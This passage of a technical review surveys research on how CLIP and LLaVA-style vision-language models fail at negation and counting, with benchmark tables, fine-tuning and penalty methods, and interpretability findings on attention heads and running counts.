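Alhamoud and colleagues tried to supply the missing training data. They started with about 10 million captioned web images. For each image, a language model proposed objects that could plausibly be present, an object detector checked that they were absent, and the language model mentioned them in the caption as absent. Some of the data were four-choice questions. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO.

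| Fine-tuning data | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Four-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and four-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Two thirds of the improvement in negated retrieval came from fine-tuning on the original captions, which rarely mention what is absent. Only the negated data improved scores on the four-choice questions. The model trained on questions of the same form scored highest on them but improved little at retrieval.

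For NegationCLIP, Park and colleagues used a smaller dataset of 229,000 captions. About a third came from questions about pictures that people had answered "no", so these captions deny actions and attributes as well as objects. The smallest CLIP's VALSE score rose from 71.0% to 73.8% when the absent objects in the captions were chosen at random, and to 80.2% when they were plausible. For the larger ViT-L/14, plausible objects raised the score only about one point more than random ones.

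The next table combines three papers' results for versions of ViT-B/32. The CC-Neg and NegRefCOCOg scores come from Xu, and the "no X" scores come from Alshehri and colleagues' retrieval test. The last column shows results on COCO-Confusion, Kim and colleagues' benchmark, which uses queries such as "a car but no traffic light". Its galleries always include pictures that contain both, so a model can't do well by ignoring the traffic light. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when the right pictures rank above the others.

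| Model | CC-Neg (chance 50%) | NegRefCOCOg (chance 50%) | "No X" (chance 50%) | COCO-Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 63.2 |
| NegCLIP | – | – | 9.3% | 64.4 |
| ConCLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% | 17.2% | – |
| CLIP with NegBench's captions and questions | – | – | 12.7% | 68.8 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% | 19.0% | 72.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.5% | – | – |

Fine-tuning helps, but none of these models has learned to rank images without X above images with X when given "no X". The model that gained 15 points on NegBench's questions gained only 1.5 on "no X".

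*Know-Thy-Not* attributes this to CLIP's use of a single vector for each caption. Kim and colleagues prove that one part of CLIP's training objective, which pulls matching pairs together, gives the model no reason to count an unwanted object against a picture rather than ignore it. Pictures that match "a car without a traffic light" contain no traffic lights, so this part of the loss stays the same however far the caption vector points toward or away from traffic lights. But CLIP's loss also pushes mismatched pairs apart, and a mismatched picture containing a traffic light would give the model that reason. Kim and colleagues reply that such hard negatives teach only a general shift for all negated captions, as happened with ConCLIP. Their argument explains why ordinary training rarely produces the right vectors, but it doesn't show that they can't exist, and neither does the proof in *Is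 CLIP ideal?* that negation conflicts with other requirements.

### Tuning only the front layers

Xu's Omni-NegCLIP combines both kinds of negation in one training objective. It pushes a picture away from captions that deny its contents and pulls it towards captions that correctly mention an absence. Another term separates captions with the added absence from those without it.

To decide which layers to train, Xu fine-tuned each of the text encoder's 12 layers separately and found that the early ones learned both tasks better. This fits the tracing results, in which the word's influence leaves its own position at layer 4. Omni-NegCLIP therefore trains only layers 1 to 6 and the final projection.

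The evidence that this choice matters is weak. On NegRefCOCOg, training six layers gave 64.5% and training all twelve gave 63.2%, a difference of six expressions out of 440. Omni-NegCLIP leads NegationCLIP by three expressions. Its much larger lead on CC-Neg comes from the test where the negated caption is always wrong. Still, Omni-NegCLIP reaches 99.6% there without ConCLIP's drop on the other test, which suggests that it has learned to do more than avoid negated captions.

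Another recent version, *HANCLIP* (2026), improves more on NegBench's mixed descriptions ("A but not B") than on purely negated ones. This may be because mixed descriptions also name something that is in the picture.

### Adding a separate penalty

Other repairs leave CLIP's encoders frozen and subtract something from its score. CLIPGlasses, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not Just What's There*, adds two small trained modules. One, called Lens, takes vectors from the first three layers and the last layer of the text encoder and predicts the vector of the negated concept. For "no dog", its target is CLIP's own vector for a sentence saying that the image shows a dog. The other, called Frame, predicts how strongly to penalise that concept. The new score is

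$$S=S_{\text{CLIP}}-\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{neg}},0),$$

where $S_{\text{neg}}$ is the picture's similarity to the negated concept and $\lambda$ is the strength. A classifier switches the penalty off for captions without negation. Frame gives a larger $\lambda$ for "no" than for "may not be".

After training on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on that benchmark, slightly below ConCLIP. On NegBench's COCO questions, it scored 34.5%, compared with 25.7% for ConCLIP. The modules barely reduced ordinary recognition, as ImageNet accuracy fell from 53.9% to 53.3%, compared with 51.0% for ConCLIP. Xiao and colleagues don't give a NegBench score for unmodified CLIP, but Alhamoud and colleagues report 39%, which is higher than CLIPGlasses' score. Unless the two papers used different versions of the questions, the modules made CLIP worse on this test.

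Alshehri and colleagues don't train anything. For the query "umbrella and no person", their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the concepts and marks "person" as negated.
2. CLIP scores the picture for each concept separately, and a fixed formula converts the scores to probabilities, say 0.9 for "umbrella" and 0.8 for "person".
3. The method replaces the probability of a negated concept with one minus that probability, here 0.2.
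4. It combines 0.9 and 0.2 with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number. The result is 0.33. If the probability for "person" had been 0.1, the result would have been 0.90.
5. It uses this result to raise or lower CLIP's original similarity score.

This raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5% on their own benchmark of "and", "or" and "not", where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 60.3%, and ordinary retrieval performance stayed the same. Kim and colleagues find the negated concept with a grammar parser, remove it from the caption vector and subtract a penalty if the picture contains it. Their method scores 82.8 on COCO-Confusion, ten points above NegationCLIP.

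These results strongly suggest that CLIP recognises individual objects well enough, and that most errors arise when one similarity score has to combine them. They provide less evidence about whether CLIP's text encoder encodes which noun a "no" applies to, because a parser or a language model supplies that information.

A penalty on objects also doesn't cover every kind of negation. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) rewrites "no shirt" as "a shirt" and uses the affirmative version as counter-evidence. One version of the method scored 62.6% on the NegRefCOCOg expressions that deny an object, but 44.8% on those that deny an attribute or state, such as "is not open".

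### What NegBench's retrieval scores count

NegBench's retrieval task accepts only one photograph as correct for each caption. Many kitchens in COCO contain no people, so a model asked for a clean kitchen with no people can return one and still be marked wrong. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* measured the effect of these false negatives by having Qwen3-VL-32B judge each top result. The judge first checked whether the picture matched the rest of the caption and, if it did, whether the negated thing was absent. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

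| Model | Top result is the labelled photograph | Top result fits the rest of the caption | It also respects the negation | Share of fitting results that respect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 26% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 37% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 28% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

CLIP's top result satisfied the whole caption 40.3% of the time, although the benchmark gave it credit for only 24%. The last column is more useful for comparing the repairs. NegCLIP has by far the best retrieval score because it is better at matching the affirmative part of the caption. Among results that fit that part, NegCLIP's leave out the excluded object hardly more often than CLIP's. For all four models, more than 85% of these fitting results leave it out, probably because most pictures that fit a long caption don't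 contain the excluded object anyway. The task therefore mainly measures ordinary retrieval, and COCO-Confusion is a better test of negation.

### Chest X-rays

Negation is common in radiology, where reports often list the conditions a patient doesn't have. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on chest X-rays. The models first chose between two conditions, and then between statements that the image does or doesn't show lung opacity. Accuracy was lower on the second task, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. CONCH was designed for pathology, so its result is weak evidence about models made for X-rays.

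In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) studied CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays. When they searched for images without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the model often returned images that showed it. Fine-tuning the text encoder on 230 images improved retrieval for negated queries by about 10%. A version of ConCLIP's method, which paired each image and description with an opposite one, improved it by nearly 15% but made retrieval slightly worse for affirmative queries.

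The opposite images may have protected this model from ConCLIP's collapse, since each negated description was correct for some of the images. But the training data covered only one condition, so the model never had to distinguish one negated finding from another. The test set also had only 70 images, and a hospital search would have to handle many conditions, often with several affirmed and denied in the same sentence.

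## Does adding a language model solve negation?

Adding a language model helps with negation but doesn't solve it. Recent LLaVA-style models answer negated questions better than LLaVA-1.5 did, but they still often give the answer that the question excludes. They also often report that a missing object is present, which can happen even when the question contains no negation word.

### Three tasks

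It helps to separate three tasks:

- **Is there a dog?** When the picture shows an empty lawn, the model has to notice an absence. It doesn't have to process "no" or "not".
- **Is it true that there is no dog?** The model has to work out whether a dog is present and then apply "no" to the result.
- **Which of these is not a dog?** If the picture shows a dog and a cat, the model has to recognise the dog and exclude it. Nothing is missing from the picture.

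The second task can go wrong in several ways. The table shows the answers of three imaginary models, each with a single fault.

| Picture | Statement | Right answer | Ignores "no" | Always assumes a dog | Always answers "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "There is a dog" | true | true | true | true |
| Dog | "There is no dog" | false | true | false | true |
| No dog | "There is a dog" | false | false | true | true |
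| No dog | "There is no dog" | true | false | false | true |

All three models make different errors but score 50%, so the average score doesn't distinguish them. Scores on this task are hard to find for recent models. The third kind of error is a realistic concern because LLaVA-1.5 has a strong tendency to answer "true" to statements about position.

### Seeing that something is missing

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the first task on nine models released that year. Each of its 452 edited photographs lacks one essential part of the object, such as the spout of a kettle, and the models had to say whether that part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. They correctly answered "not visible" for 40–70% of the edited photographs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.1%. On the original photographs,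 all nine were right at least 94% of the time.

Three people who answered the same question were right on 98% of the edited pictures. The pictures are deliberately difficult for models because kettles almost always have spouts, so the scores don't show how often these models would say there was a dog on an empty lawn. Adding a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part helped every model, but 44–85% of the initial errors remained.

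An earlier study, *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a word in the question can override what LLaVA-1.5 recognises. It used 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying on a meadow or on a bed. LLaVA answered yes-or-no questions correctly 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 48.0% when it was "no". When the question didn't suggest an answer ("What is the dog lying on?"), it was right 88.6% of the time.

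Kim and colleagues then looked for neurons that respond differently to a word when the picture doesn't show what it names. Most were in the middle layers. Setting 900 of these neurons to zero, about 0.26% of the total, lowered accuracy on the "no" questions from 48.0% to 41.5%. Doubling their activity raised accuracy to 50.5%, while changing random neurons made a difference of at most half a percentage point. LLaVA therefore uses an internal signal of absence, but strengthening it corrected few errors. Kim and colleagues selected the neurons using the same questions, so the effect on new questions could be smaller.

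Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured how well each method separated edited from original pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the language model's vectors reached 0.89–0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's immediate answer. When they added the average difference between the vectors for edited and original pictures to the model's vectors, the accuracy of its reasoned answers rose from 62.6% to 71.7%, averaged over both kinds of picture.

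The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have detected the editing instead of the missing part. The probe already worked at the second layer, and most edited pictures had a different resolution from the originals before processing. A better control would be to edit both pictures in each pair but remove the essential part from only one.

Attention may also handle absence poorly. *AbsenceBench* (2025) finds that language models struggle to identify what is missing from a text, and suggests that this is because missing text leaves no tokens to attend to.

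### Choosing the answer that "not" allows

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests the third task with 7,379 questions about pictures. GPT-4o negated each question, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", for example. Each question has two options, and negation swaps which one is correct. A model that ignored "not" would therefore score 100% minus its score on the original questions.

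| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Expected if it ignored "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 26.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 7.8% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 12.5% |

Molmo-1B scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have ignored "not". People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

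In some model families, a middle-sized model did worse than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models answer more of the original questions correctly, so ignoring "not" leads them to more wrong answers on the negated versions, until they are large enough to process the word. This explains little of the difference between the two LLaVA-1.5 models, because the larger one was only 1 point better on the original questions but almost 8 points worse on the negated ones. Limited training on negation may also contribute, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not".

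Newer models do better, and instructions can help further. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) had models write a one-sentence strategy for each type of negated question, such as choosing the option with the incorrect attribute, and then added that strategy to the prompt. They also built DNVQA, a test of 1,000 questions that express negation without the words "not", "no" or "without".

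| Model | NegVQA | NegVQA with strategy | DNVQA | DNVQA with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% | 50.5% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% | 46.7% | 56.9% |

Since the pictures and questions stayed the same, the gains show that some errors came from how the models handled negation. But with two options, a model can follow a strategy like this by finding the answer to the original question and choosing the other one. A randomly chosen strategy gave the three larger models about 60% of the average gain on NegVQA, so a large part of the benefit didn't depend on the type of question. Telling Qwen3-VL-2B to answer the positive question first and then choose the other option, however, lowered its score from 51.0% to 29.8%, perhaps because it often stopped after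 the first step.

Open questions avoid this shortcut. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the color of the clean shirt?" and then "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" They counted only cases where the first answer was right, so the model had already recognised the shirt and its colour. Across the models tested, including two without image input, the average share of answers that changed ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%. The table covers the models that accept images. Its text column is an average calculated from the paper's four text collections.

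| Model | Text questions | Photographs (GQA) | Rendered scenes (PTR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 46.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.5% | 58.3% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.9% | 55.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4% | 61.4% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8% | 73.7% | 68.6% |

Most models changed their answers more often for pictures than for text, so images don't seem to make "not" harder to apply. However, the picture and text questions cover different topics, and the wording is odd enough that a model might treat a question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error. The paper also gives no human score for comparison.

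### How text-only models process "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-only models with roughly 7 billion parameters each on 648 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ by one word, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one for 92–97% of the positive prompts, but only 45–58% of the negated ones.

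Yet "not" shifted the logits in the right direction for at least 95% of pairs. Suppose "frog" and "dog" have logits of 9 and 4 after the positive prompt, and 7 and 6 after the negated one. The gap shrinks from 5 to 1, but the model still answers "frog". Similarly, in CLIP, "not" lowers the score of a picture with a dog, but by too little to change the ranking.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift develops in several steps:

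1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a classifier detects the negation there almost perfectly.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries the result to the last position. Replacing its output with that from the positive prompt often switches the answer.
3. Attention around layer 17 works against the negation by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian".

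Zhou and colleagues tested the third step by letting the last position attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onward. With the best layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8–21 points, to 64–69%. The last position's attention to other tokens in the later layers therefore causes many of the errors, but about a third of the negated prompts still failed.

Zhou and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine what the middle layers contribute. For "not gas", the layers' output promoted "solid", and for a place not near the ocean, it promoted "inland". A language model identified such promoted words for more than 80% of prompts, but identified suppressed words related to the negated concept for only about 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase and, to a lesser extent, suppress the original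 concept. The criterion was lenient, because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

Yoon and colleagues give a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They patched only the part of an attention output that came from a chosen group of words, and measured how much of the difference between the original and negated runs this reversed. The route from "not" to words such as "the capital of" mattered most in layers 8–11, where patching it reversed 15.1% of the difference. Routes from these and other words to the last position mattered most in layers 22–25, where patching each route reversed 21.9%. Patching the direct route from "not" to the last position never reversed more than 1.3%.

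At the last position, negation shifts the vectors of different questions in a similar direction. Subtracting the average shift at layer 24 restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The subtraction was much less effective in Qwen3.5-9B (11.6% compared with 1.1%) and had no effect at the same layer in Llama 3.1-8B.

In later layers, some heads attend less to "Spain" and so retrieve "Madrid" less strongly. Other heads promote city names in general, and certain neurons promote a particular city, such as Paris. Restoring five heads and 256 neurons to the values they have without negation reversed 35.2% of the difference, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen heads and neurons. The promoted city depends little on the answer the model has to exclude, so a model that promotes Paris may wrongly answer "Paris" when asked "What is not the capital of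 France?"

These analyses used successful cases, but Yoon and colleagues also studied failures on text questions. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't. Removing the contributions of such heads and doubling the neurons' response to negation changed 42% of the failed answers. The mechanism is therefore active in failed runs but often too weak. Models also repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it, which fits this finding.

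In both studies, "not" has an effect by the middle layers, but the model can still give the original answer. The studies differ on whether a separate later mechanism overrides the negation or the negation is too weak to begin with. The prompts may explain some of this difference. "Not a gas" suggests a natural alternative, "solid", which a model can construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" only excludes one city.

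### Does the same mechanism handle images?

There is some indirect evidence that adding a language model solves negation. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on text questions to move further away from answers it was confident in. On their five other question collections, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. About 70% of those questions come with pictures, so the improvement almost certainly extended to images.

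There is little direct evidence of how LLaVA-style models process negation internally. The patching results above are averages over text and image questions, so they don't show what happens when the information to be excluded is in the picture. If the mechanism is the same, "not" should make the last position attend less to the image tokens that show the shirt, just as it attends less to "Spain". The neurons that Kim and colleagues found respond when something is absent from the picture, but the questions in that study contained no negation.

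An experiment on the second task could separate the two kinds of failure:

1. Take photographs of dogs and remove the dog from one copy of each. Make an unrelated edit to the other copy, so that traces of editing don't reveal the answer.
2. Ask a LLaVA-style model to judge "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" for both copies, and sort its errors using the first table in this section.
3. Keep the statement the same and patch vectors between the two pictures to find where the model uses the dog's absence. Then keep the picture the same and patch between the two statements to find where it uses "no".
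4. Repair the failed runs in two ways. First, insert vectors that carry the dog's absence from a similar picture that the model judged correctly. Separately, strengthen the negation direction, computed from text-only prompts.

If only the first repair works, the model did not represent the absence. If only the second works, the model represented the absence but applied "no" too weakly, and a direction learned from text also controls negation about images. Applying random directions of the same length, and checking that the model still judges true statements to be true, would show whether either repair merely pushes the model towards a particular answer.

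## How do these models count, and why do they fail on mixed groups?

LLaVA-style models count a few identical objects fairly well, but their accuracy falls as the number of objects grows, and often falls further when a picture mixes several kinds. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some find that a model represents the right count internally but outputs a different number, while others find that the internal count itself becomes unreliable. Most of the evidence about internal counts comes from pictures with only one kind of object, so it may not explain the failures on mixed groups.

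### One, two or three kinds of shape

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on VLMCountBench, a set of computer-drawn pictures of circles, squares and triangles. Each picture has one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each kind scattered at random. The shapes are the same size and never overlap. The models had to give a separate count for each kind, and the table shows how many of these counts were exactly right.

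| Model | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

Guo and colleagues call counting reliable when a picture has only one kind of shape, but even the best model got 40% of those counts wrong. Average accuracy across all eight models falls from 45% to 40% and then 31% as more kinds of shape are mixed. But the average number of shapes per picture also rises, from about 10 to 21 and then 31, so the drop may come from the number of shapes rather than the mixture.

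*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that separate the two factors better. Every picture has one to nine objects of a fixed size, and the sets differ only in whether the objects share a colour or a shape. The model has to give the total number of objects, so it doesn't have to select which ones to count.

| Objects in the picture | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
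|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour, one shape | 23.7% | 39.7% | 69.8% | 90.6% |
| Several colours, one shape | 29.8% | 39.9% | 71.9% | 92.3% |
| One colour, several shapes | 24.2% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| Several colours and shapes | 26.5% | 34.6% | 71.5% | 79.3% |

When the number of objects stays the same, mixing shapes lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 24 points if the objects share a colour and by 13 points if they don't. The other three models show no consistent effect, although the two InternVL2 models make so many errors on every set that a small effect would be hard to detect.

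### Selecting, separating and tallying

To count the circles in a picture of three circles and five triangles, a model has to select the circles, separate each circle from its neighbours, tally them, and output the total. Errors at different steps lead to different wrong answers.

| Fault | Answer |
|---|---|
| Selects all the shapes | 8 |
| Gives the triangles' count to the circles | 5 |
| Treats two neighbouring circles as one | 2 |
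| Tallies one circle twice | 4 |
| Tallies correctly but says another number | any |

Guo and colleagues report the models' average relative error but not the individual wrong answers. The average is enough to rule out some faults. If two groups each have a random size between 1 and 20, a model that swaps their counts is off by 136% on average. Qwen2.5's average error on pictures with two kinds of shape was only 5%, so it could have swapped the counts in at most about 4% of its answers, yet 44% of its answers were wrong. Reporting the total for both groups would produce even larger errors. When Qwen2.5 was wrong, it was off by about 11% on average, or roughly one shape in nine.

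Most of its errors on mixed groups are therefore near misses. This suggests that the errors arise in separating or tallying, although mistaking a single square for a circle would also produce a near miss. Weaker models may confuse whole groups more often. Kimi-VL's average error on three kinds was 30%, high enough that it could be swapping groups in about a fifth of its answers.

Guo and colleagues also told the models to count one kind of shape, then the next. Qwen2.5 scored 35% with this instruction and 60% without it, but 60% is also its score on pictures with only one kind of shape. The two scores may therefore come from different pictures, in which case they don't show that the instruction did any harm.

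### CLIP's counting

CLIP-type models also struggle to tell several objects apart and count them, according to earlier work that Guo and colleagues cite. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on additional counting data and introduced CountBench, which tests whether a model can match the number in a caption to the picture. Researchers now use CountBench for LLaVA-style models too.

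Training on captions with a single number doesn't necessarily teach a model to count each kind of object in a mixed group. To match a caption about five dogs, the image vector only has to indicate "five" and "dogs". To score "three circles and five triangles" above "five circles and three triangles", CLIP would also have to bind each number to a shape, and its similarity score doesn't reflect most bindings of this kind. CLIP has a "counting" head, but that isn't evidence that it binds numbers to shapes.

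### Photographs that suggest a wrong number

Models from 2026 still make many counting errors on difficult photographs. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,586 images that each suggest at least one plausible wrong count, called a decoy. One image shows six bottles in packaging printed with "24". In others, a mirror makes objects appear twice, or the objects to be counted are mixed with similar ones. The models answered each question twice, once in its original form and once with a cue such as "Do not count mirrored objects", which gives the rule but not the answer.

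| Model | Without cue | With cue | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 28.2% | 49.9% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 38.7% | 13.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% | 12.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1% | 32.9% | 15.8 |

An image entered the benchmark only if three other frontier models had all miscounted it, so these scores don't measure how often the models miscount ordinary photographs. The differences between the two columns are more informative. Telling GPT-6 Astra to count carefully added only 3.1 points, and a cue for the wrong type of decoy added 1.7, so the gain of 22.1 points depended almost entirely on naming the right rule.

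The benefit also depended on the type of decoy. For five of the seven types, including similar-looking objects, cues added between 11 and 32 points on average. They added 5.5 points for regular rows or grids, which can lead a model to extrapolate, and only 1.7 for dense or irregular fields of objects. Of the steps above, a cue helps a model select objects, but it can't help much with separating or tallying a crowd of them.

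Part of the selection problem may come from how the questions are worded. When the researchers replaced "are there" with "are visible", Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose by 6.7 points in a single run. A reflected apple is visible in a picture, but whether it is one of the apples that "are there" depends on what the person asking wants to know. Describing a practical purpose for the count corrected only 12–33% of the errors, depending on the type of decoy.

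### From image tokens to a number

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced how count information moves through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 100 pairs of pictures that had matching layouts but different numbers of black dots, for example three and five. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the vectors at some tokens with those from the second, and checked whether the answer changed from "three" to "five".

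Before layer 15, replacing all the image tokens reliably changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of replacing the last token of the prompt grew, peaking at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had little effect at any layer. The logit lens results at the last token match this pattern. The right number enters the top ten words between layers 19 and 26 and ranks first by layers 27–28.

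The information that determines the answer therefore moves from the image tokens to the end of the prompt in layers 15–22. But the experiment doesn't show where the model counts the dots. Replacing all the image tokens would change the answer even if each token indicated only whether it contained a dot.

Che and colleagues then patched the attention heads one at a time and found that 43 of 784 had a clear effect on the answer. To interpret a head, they used a method called HeadLens, which isolates the head's contribution to the residual stream and converts it into scores for words:

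$$\ell_i=U\,T(\tilde h_i W_O)+c.$$

Here $\tilde h_i$ is the output of head $i$ with all the other heads set to zero, $W_O$ is the layer's output matrix, $T$ is a learned translation to the format of the final layer, and $U$ and $c$ produce the word scores. From these scores and the attention patterns, the researchers describe four groups of heads:

- **Visual grounding heads**, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects and produce words for colours and shapes.
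- **Cross-modal routing heads**, mainly in layers 18–24, attend to the objects and produce number words.
- **Counting aggregation heads**, in late layers, produce number words but attend little to the image, so they probably use information that earlier heads have already moved.
- **Awareness heads** are two late heads. One produces "1" whenever the picture contains any object. The other mixes numbers with words such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and "difficult" for many.

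There is good causal evidence for the handover between layers, but less for the roles of the heads. Those roles are labeled largely from the words each head produces, and a head that produces "three" may have worked out the number or only copied it. The word "difficult" is also weak evidence that a head estimates difficulty, since the word may just appear often with large numbers in the training text.

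Che and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons. They trained the attention in selected layers to focus on the objects and sharpened the attention of the important heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on realistic generated pictures and from 58.8% to 64.2% on photographs. Fine-tuning without these attention changes reached 79.8% and 61.7%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the circuit.

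### Running counts in the image tokens

The tallying seems to begin in the image tokens. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a method they call CountScope:

1. The model processes a picture of, say, five squares, and the researchers save the vectors for the region around one of them.
2. They insert these vectors into a much simpler input, which has a placeholder object followed by a question about how many there are.
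3. The number the model gives indicates what count the inserted vectors carry.

In pictures with five objects, the regions carried a running count that followed the order in which the language model receives the image. If each region carried information only about its own square, the answer would always be "one". The first region produced "one" with probability 0.51, the second "two" with 0.63, and the third "three" with 0.71. The fourth was less clear, with 0.34 for "four" and 0.49 for "five". The last produced "five" with 0.76. Lists of repeated words gave much clearer results, with probabilities above 0.8 for every count up to nine.

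Background patches can also contain information about the count. In the largest pictures tested, they produced the right number with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the objects. Neo and colleagues found number words at background tokens, but LLaVA's descriptions didn't depend on them. CountScope adds evidence that background tokens can influence the answer when the question is about number.

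To test whether the model continues a running count, Hasani and colleagues took the last $k$ objects from one picture and inserted their vectors in place of the first $k$ objects in another. If the count continues from the inserted objects, the answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}}+N_{\text{target}}-k.$$

With five objects in the source, four in the target and two inserted, the prediction is seven. The researchers measured the effect with a causal influence score:

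$$\text{CI}=\tfrac12\big[(P^*(\tilde r)-P(\tilde r))+(P(r')-P^*(r'))\big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the predicted answer, $r'$ is the original one, and the star marks the run with inserted vectors. If the probability of "seven" rises from 0.05 to 0.65 and that of "four" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.6. The average score was 0.42–0.51 with two or three inserted objects and 0.22–0.33 with one. The model therefore often continued the count, but far from always.

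The model's answer seems to depend on the largest running count in the picture. When the last object came from a picture with more objects, the model tended to give that picture's count. When the last object came from a picture with fewer objects, it tended to answer one less than the target's own count, as if it had used the second-to-last object. The scores for this rule were 0.66–0.82 with one inserted object and 0.80–0.89 with two.

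### Does each kind have its own count?

Image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them, so they can't limit their running counts to the kind of object named in the question. Either they keep a separate count for every kind, or the model has to select the right objects and tally them later.

Hasani and colleagues found evidence that the models count each kind of object separately when objects of the same kind are next to each other. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last item in each group encoded the count for its own group more strongly than the overall count. They found the same result with pictures. In text, the count for a kind also restarted after a long interruption. If two apples came before three oranges and four more apples, the last apple encoded "four" rather than "six". The count continued when only a single item interrupted it.

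If image tokens behave in the same way, this could explain why models fail on VLMCountBench. Its shapes are scattered at random, so the model receives circles and triangles in an irregular order, and its count of circles could restart several times. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments on restarting used only text, and the experiments on pictures kept each group in a block. If it is correct, a model should count circles more accurately when they are all in one part of the picture than when triangles separate them.

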